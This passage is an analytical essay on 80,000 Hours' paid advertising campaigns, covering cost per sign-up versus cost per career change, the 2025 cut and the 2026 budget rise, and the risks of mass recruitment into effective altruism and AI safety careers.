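That leaves two main possible explanations for 2024. New subscribers may not have been very interested in the advice, or people may have been moving from websites to video more generally. Hours spent on the podcast grew by 22% that year, almost entirely because of video, while its audio audience stayed about the same. 80,000 Hours could test the two explanations by comparing time spent on the site among people who first found it in different ways. If readers who came through friends or search also spent less time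 there in 2024, the advertising was not the cause.

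## Whom the campaigns reached, and whether mass recruitment serves AI safety

The earliest evidence that advertising can change careers comes from the small social media test of 2017, after which 70 people told 80,000 Hours that their plans had changed in some way. Forristal's post doesn't say what the ads cost, but 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) gives a cost and some early results for what appears to be the same test.

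### Eight promising people

Staff spent $11,000 on Facebook ads aimed at top-university students and graduates in their twenties. After six months the ads had brought in about 3,500 newsletter subscribers at an average cost of about $3 each, though the marginal cost was closer to $5. Thirteen had applied for advising. Staff had confirmed three plan changes, all rated 1, a rating for fairly small steps such as switching graduate programme or pledging to donate. They had also flagged eight people as "potential 10s". A 10 usually meant that someone had entered one of the careers 80,000 Hours most recommended.

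If this is the same test, 70 people, or 2% of the subscribers, later reported a change, at a cost of about $157 each. The three confirmed changes represent less than 0.1% of subscribers and cost about $3,700 each. The later count is higher partly because another year had passed and partly because the question was much looser.

At the time, 80,000 Hours scored plan changes in points and was spending under $500 per point across the whole organisation. It assumed that recruiting a subscriber might account for half the total cost of changing someone's plans. On those figures, the ads had to produce at least 44 points to be as cost-effective as its other work. They had produced three, so at least five of the eight potential 10-point changes had to happen. In a later post, Forristal reported only "at least one" success of that kind. In 2017, staff judged the method "probably not especially attractive"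 and decided not to scale it up, though they wanted to try narrower audiences.

In 2022 the organisation scaled up its marketing, with far more money available. Forristal knew that the people who arrived through marketing were less "inclined" than other users, which is 80,000 Hours' term for being likely to eventually move into work on a pressing problem. She expected most of them never to make a high-impact career change, but argued that a low average doesn't matter if a good proportion of the newcomers are still keen.

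Even so, the keen ones have to justify the cost of the whole campaign. When a reader asked how she knew that marketing led people to high-impact jobs, Forristal repeated the argument from her post. Apart from the growth in audience, its only evidence from the new campaigns was that staff had come across several people, at conferences and in surveys and interviews, who had arrived through marketing and seemed likely to switch careers. This was encouraging, but it didn't show how often subscribers changed careers.

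### The 2025 cut

80,000 Hours spent $4.8m on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships between the start of 2023 and mid-2025. It called the results "generally strong" and wrote that on average they had met or exceeded its expectations. But its internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the ads were "not attracting particularly promising users as cost effectively as we would like". 80,000 Hours planned to cut total marketing spending from about $3m in 2024 to about $1m a year, and to put more effort into videos and other material that spreads without paid promotion. It planned to continue the book giveaway, because the findings did not apply to it.

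Spending on ads and sponsorships probably fell by more than those totals suggest. At the 2022 average price, giving away as many books as in 2024 would cost about $750,000. That would leave $250,000 for everything else, compared with the average of $1.9m a year previously spent on ads and sponsorships alone. But fewer new subscribers would order fewer books, which would leave more for ads and sponsorships, so the actual cut may have been smaller than this estimate implies.

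It may seem odd to call a campaign's results strong and then cut it by more than half. But a campaign can do well on sign-ups and badly on careers:

cost per plan change = cost per sign-up ÷ share of sign-ups who change plans

Each extra sign-up in 2022 cost an estimated $18. If 2% of those people change their plans, each change costs $900. If only 0.1% do, each change costs $18,000. Both percentages are assumptions taken from the range that 80,000 Hours guessed for its 2017 ads, not measured results for the later campaigns. Halving the cost of a sign-up is worthwhile, but the gain is small compared with a twentyfold difference in the share of people who change their plans. At these rates, paying $90 for a sign-up from the 2% audience is better value than paying $5 for one from the 0.1% audience.

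The formula also overstates the effect of advertising, because some people would have changed their plans anyway. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours said it reduced the credit it took for individual cases for this reason, sometimes by less than 20% and sometimes by more than 80%. Plan changes also vary widely in value. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded 1,986 changes rated 1 and 21 rated 100 or higher, and it thought one change rated 100 did more good than a hundred rated 1.

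Results that rare are almost useless for judging a single campaign. Suppose 1 in 10,000 subscribers eventually makes one of the most valuable changes, as 80,000 Hours once estimated for its newsletter. The sponsorship that brought in 18,000 people would then lead to 1.8 such changes on average, with about a one in six chance of none. Staff would also have to wait years to find out. This is presumably why the 2025 analysis covered "promising users" rather than careers.

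80,000 Hours has not published how it defined a promising user, how it traced such people back to an ad, what each one cost, or how much it would have been willing to pay. Outsiders can't tell whether the ads missed the target narrowly or by a factor of ten, or whether sponsorships did better than digital ads. The organisation wasn't fundraising at the time and chose to write a "minimal" review, which it warned was more positive than a fuller one would have been. When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced the review on the EA Forum, the post drew three comments, none about marketing. The missing details would have been useful to other EA groups, few of which could afford to repeat a $4.8m trial.

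### A bigger budget in 2026

In May 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised for another marketer and put its marketing team's yearly budget at around $2m, double what it had planned a year earlier. The team was still sponsoring YouTubers and was "aiming to scale quickly over the next few years". New hires would control hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, or millions "if they can deploy ambitiously".

The organisation has not explained the increase. The figure may be imprecise, because the same job notice gives around $2m as the yearly spending since 2022, a period that includes both the $3m of 2024 and the cut. The notice also mentions campaign work for the new career guide, which Penguin published that month, so some of the money may have paid for its launch. Funding was probably not the obstacle, because the $2.7m marketing grant on Open Philanthropy's list came through shortly before the analysis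 and would have lasted nearly three years at the reduced rate.

The closest thing to an explanation is a general change in attitude to growth. In another hiring post that May, 80,000 Hours announced that it was trying to "scale up significantly". A reader asked why it had only 50 staff after 15 years. The reply cited several changes of chief executive and a habit of hiring too cautiously, and said that not growing sooner was probably a mistake. This exchange was about staff, so it doesn't show whether 80,000 Hours regretted cutting its advertising. De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, gave an update on the headhunting and podcast teams in August but did not mention the advertising budget.

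The marketers may have found better audiences, or better ways of recognising them. In its update on late 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that the paid marketing team was working on "stronger sub-team processes for metrics and feedback". It has not published any result from that work that overturns the 2025 finding.

### The case for advertising more

A digital marketer with more than seven years' experience argued in an EA Forum post, *EA orgs overhire comms and underhire growth*, that EA groups advertise too little. By the author's rough count, about eight in ten marketing jobs at EA organisations involve writing, media and reputation, and only one or two involve finding new people through measurable channels. As a result, the author argued, courses and fellowships run less often than they could and good candidates never hear of them. The author admitted that a marketer might be biased about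 this.

Readers reported mixed results from marketing at other organisations. Kaya Guides, a charity that uses Facebook and Instagram ads to find participants for its programme, had cut its recruitment cost to about $1 a person. EA Netherlands tripled the number of people completing its introductory course after it started working with a marketing agency and with Amplify, which does marketing for EA and AI safety organisations. A marketer who had worked at Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, had seen no return from digital channels and had found too few donors even to test one email against another.

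Amplify, which was appealing for donations at the time, reported that two people who took a course after seeing social media ads later became paid staff at AI Safety Hungary. These two hires show that ads can find people who go on to work in AI safety, but not how much it usually costs to find them.

80,000 Hours' director of growth replied to the post with three reasons for not investing more in digital marketing. The team had too little capacity to plan and run campaigns, and had failed to hire in 2024 despite spending hundreds of hours trying. Career changes take years, so feedback is slow. The evidence also suggested that digital marketing was perhaps less likely than other channels to find the people who would most value the advice.

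The shortage of staff weakens the original case for the programme, that advertising could use a lot of money with very little labour. It is also the easiest of the three problems to fix, and the 2026 job notice was an attempt to do so. Slow feedback is a reason to run long trials and keep good records. Only the last problem would still count against advertising if the team had plenty of staff and patience.

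The marketer replied to another sceptic that companies often fail several times before digital marketing works for them, while EA groups stop after the first disappointment. That may be true of a small group that has run one bad campaign, but it is hard to apply to 80,000 Hours, which had spent millions and tested hundreds of ads.

In the 2024 EA Survey, which 80,000 Hours cites in its marketing job notice, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved. Supporters could also point to this result, but the question wasn't about advertising. Respondents could name several influences, and "80,000 Hours" covers the podcast, career guide and advising as well as paid marketing.

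The timing also doesn't suggest that advertising raised the proportion. It was about the same in 2022, when large-scale advertising had only just begun, and had been rising for years before that. 80,000 Hours also sends its own users to the survey, and without the respondents it referred, the figure falls to 53%. That is still a large share for one organisation, but it measures involvement in EA, which doesn't necessarily mean working on AI safety.

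### People the ads might put off

Advertising to a mass audience can also do harm. Forristal surveyed people about very frequent ads and looked for signs of irritation in comments under the ads and in social media discussion of 80,000 Hours. Both methods miss people who leave without saying anything.

Her worry that a mediocre pitch might spoil a better one resembled a complaint from 2017, when some people said 80,000 Hours' clickbait headlines and funny images might repel the readers most likely to make valuable changes. Staff agreed to stop using memes and to check titles more carefully. But in tests, the catchier headlines often got more than twice as much traffic on Facebook, and articles with more traffic seemed to produce more good applicants for advising.

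Forristal replied that nobody will ever be sure of the best way to present these ideas, and that waiting has downsides too. This is a good argument for trying things, but a weaker one for very large campaigns, and 80,000 Hours estimates that its marketing has reached hundreds of millions of people. A small test of several messages would offend far fewer people if one of them turned out badly.

Another worry was that the ads would recruit more of the kind of people EA already attracted. Many of the most successful placements were on channels with heavily male audiences, such as those about science and engineering. One commenter feared a loop in which EA looks male, this puts women off, and recruiters return to male audiences because those respond best. Forristal accepted the risk and planned to look for ways to reach a wider mix of people.

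Later evidence on gender balance is fairly reassuring. The organisation's earlier recruits had been slightly more male than average, but in the 2024 EA Survey, 19.5% of women had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, compared with 14.3% of men. The survey figures combine every way of discovering 80,000 Hours, so YouTube sponsorships could still bring in mostly men.

### Room for more recruits

A campaign can also reach people whom the advice doesn't suit. One commenter on Forristal's post, from a working-class background, described applying for dream jobs as if they had the same chances as Ivy League graduates, and learning that they didn't. Forristal passed on a colleague's reply that most of the advice was meant for people who had a degree or planned to get one.

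80,000 Hours had raised a similar concern in 2017, that it might push people towards competitive fields such as AI safety research, where they could burn out or become discouraged. It also feared drawing unqualified people into AI policy, where a clumsy project can do damage. Its remedies were to be frank about who suits a job, to encourage people to build skills that would be useful elsewhere, and to screen applicants for advising. The first two depend on people reading more than the advertisement, and screening doesn't stop rejected applicants from entering the field.

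Forristal took seriously the risk that EA could grow too fast, with newcomers diluting what is distinctive about the movement or finding nothing useful to do. She thought the community would probably grow far more slowly than it should without campaigns like hers, but added that this was "not obviously right". Some EA leaders seem to agree with her. Analysts of the EA Survey read Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* as support for rapid growth. The survey covered only 25 people at a meeting of EA leaders, though, and 80,000 Hours helped to run it.

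The advising service provides more concrete evidence, because applications grew much faster than the number of calls. The team received about four applications for every call it held in 2022, and about seven in 2024. Staff had raised the bar for acceptance and named staffing as the main limit on growth. People who got a call rated it slightly more useful than before, at 6.03 out of 7 compared with 5.88. But thousands more people were asking for help and not getting it, and the organisation had known since 2017 that being turned down discourages some people.

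Marketing did not create this shortage. In 2018, with no active promotion, 3,800 people joined the waiting list for advice and 217 received it. The later figures don't show how many applicants came through ads, but they suggest that extra applicants were worth much less than extra advisers, unless the new applicants were unusually good.

The job board can serve far more people, but employers have to read the applications. Between 2022 and 2024, average clicks per vacancy rose from about 100 to 175. 80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 organisations about the board and found that it was sending them more weak candidates than in 2024. Their median satisfaction was unchanged at 8 out of 10. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, people from the job board made up about 21% of top candidates.

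So employers were getting more unsuitable applicants but still thought the board worth using, which is mild evidence against the fear that a larger audience would overwhelm employers. It isn't evidence about the ads, because people reach the board by many routes, and a shortage of jobs or AI-written applications could also have increased the number of weak candidates.

80,000 Hours was still missing many of the people employers wanted. Its headhunters search a database of more than 16,000 candidates on behalf of organisations working on advanced AI. According to De Santis, roughly half the people hired for those jobs had never been in the database. Some of them may have been among the newsletter's half a million subscribers without anyone noticing. To fill the gap, 80,000 Hours advertised for someone to find new sources of candidates and build partnerships with fellowships, which have already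 screened their participants.
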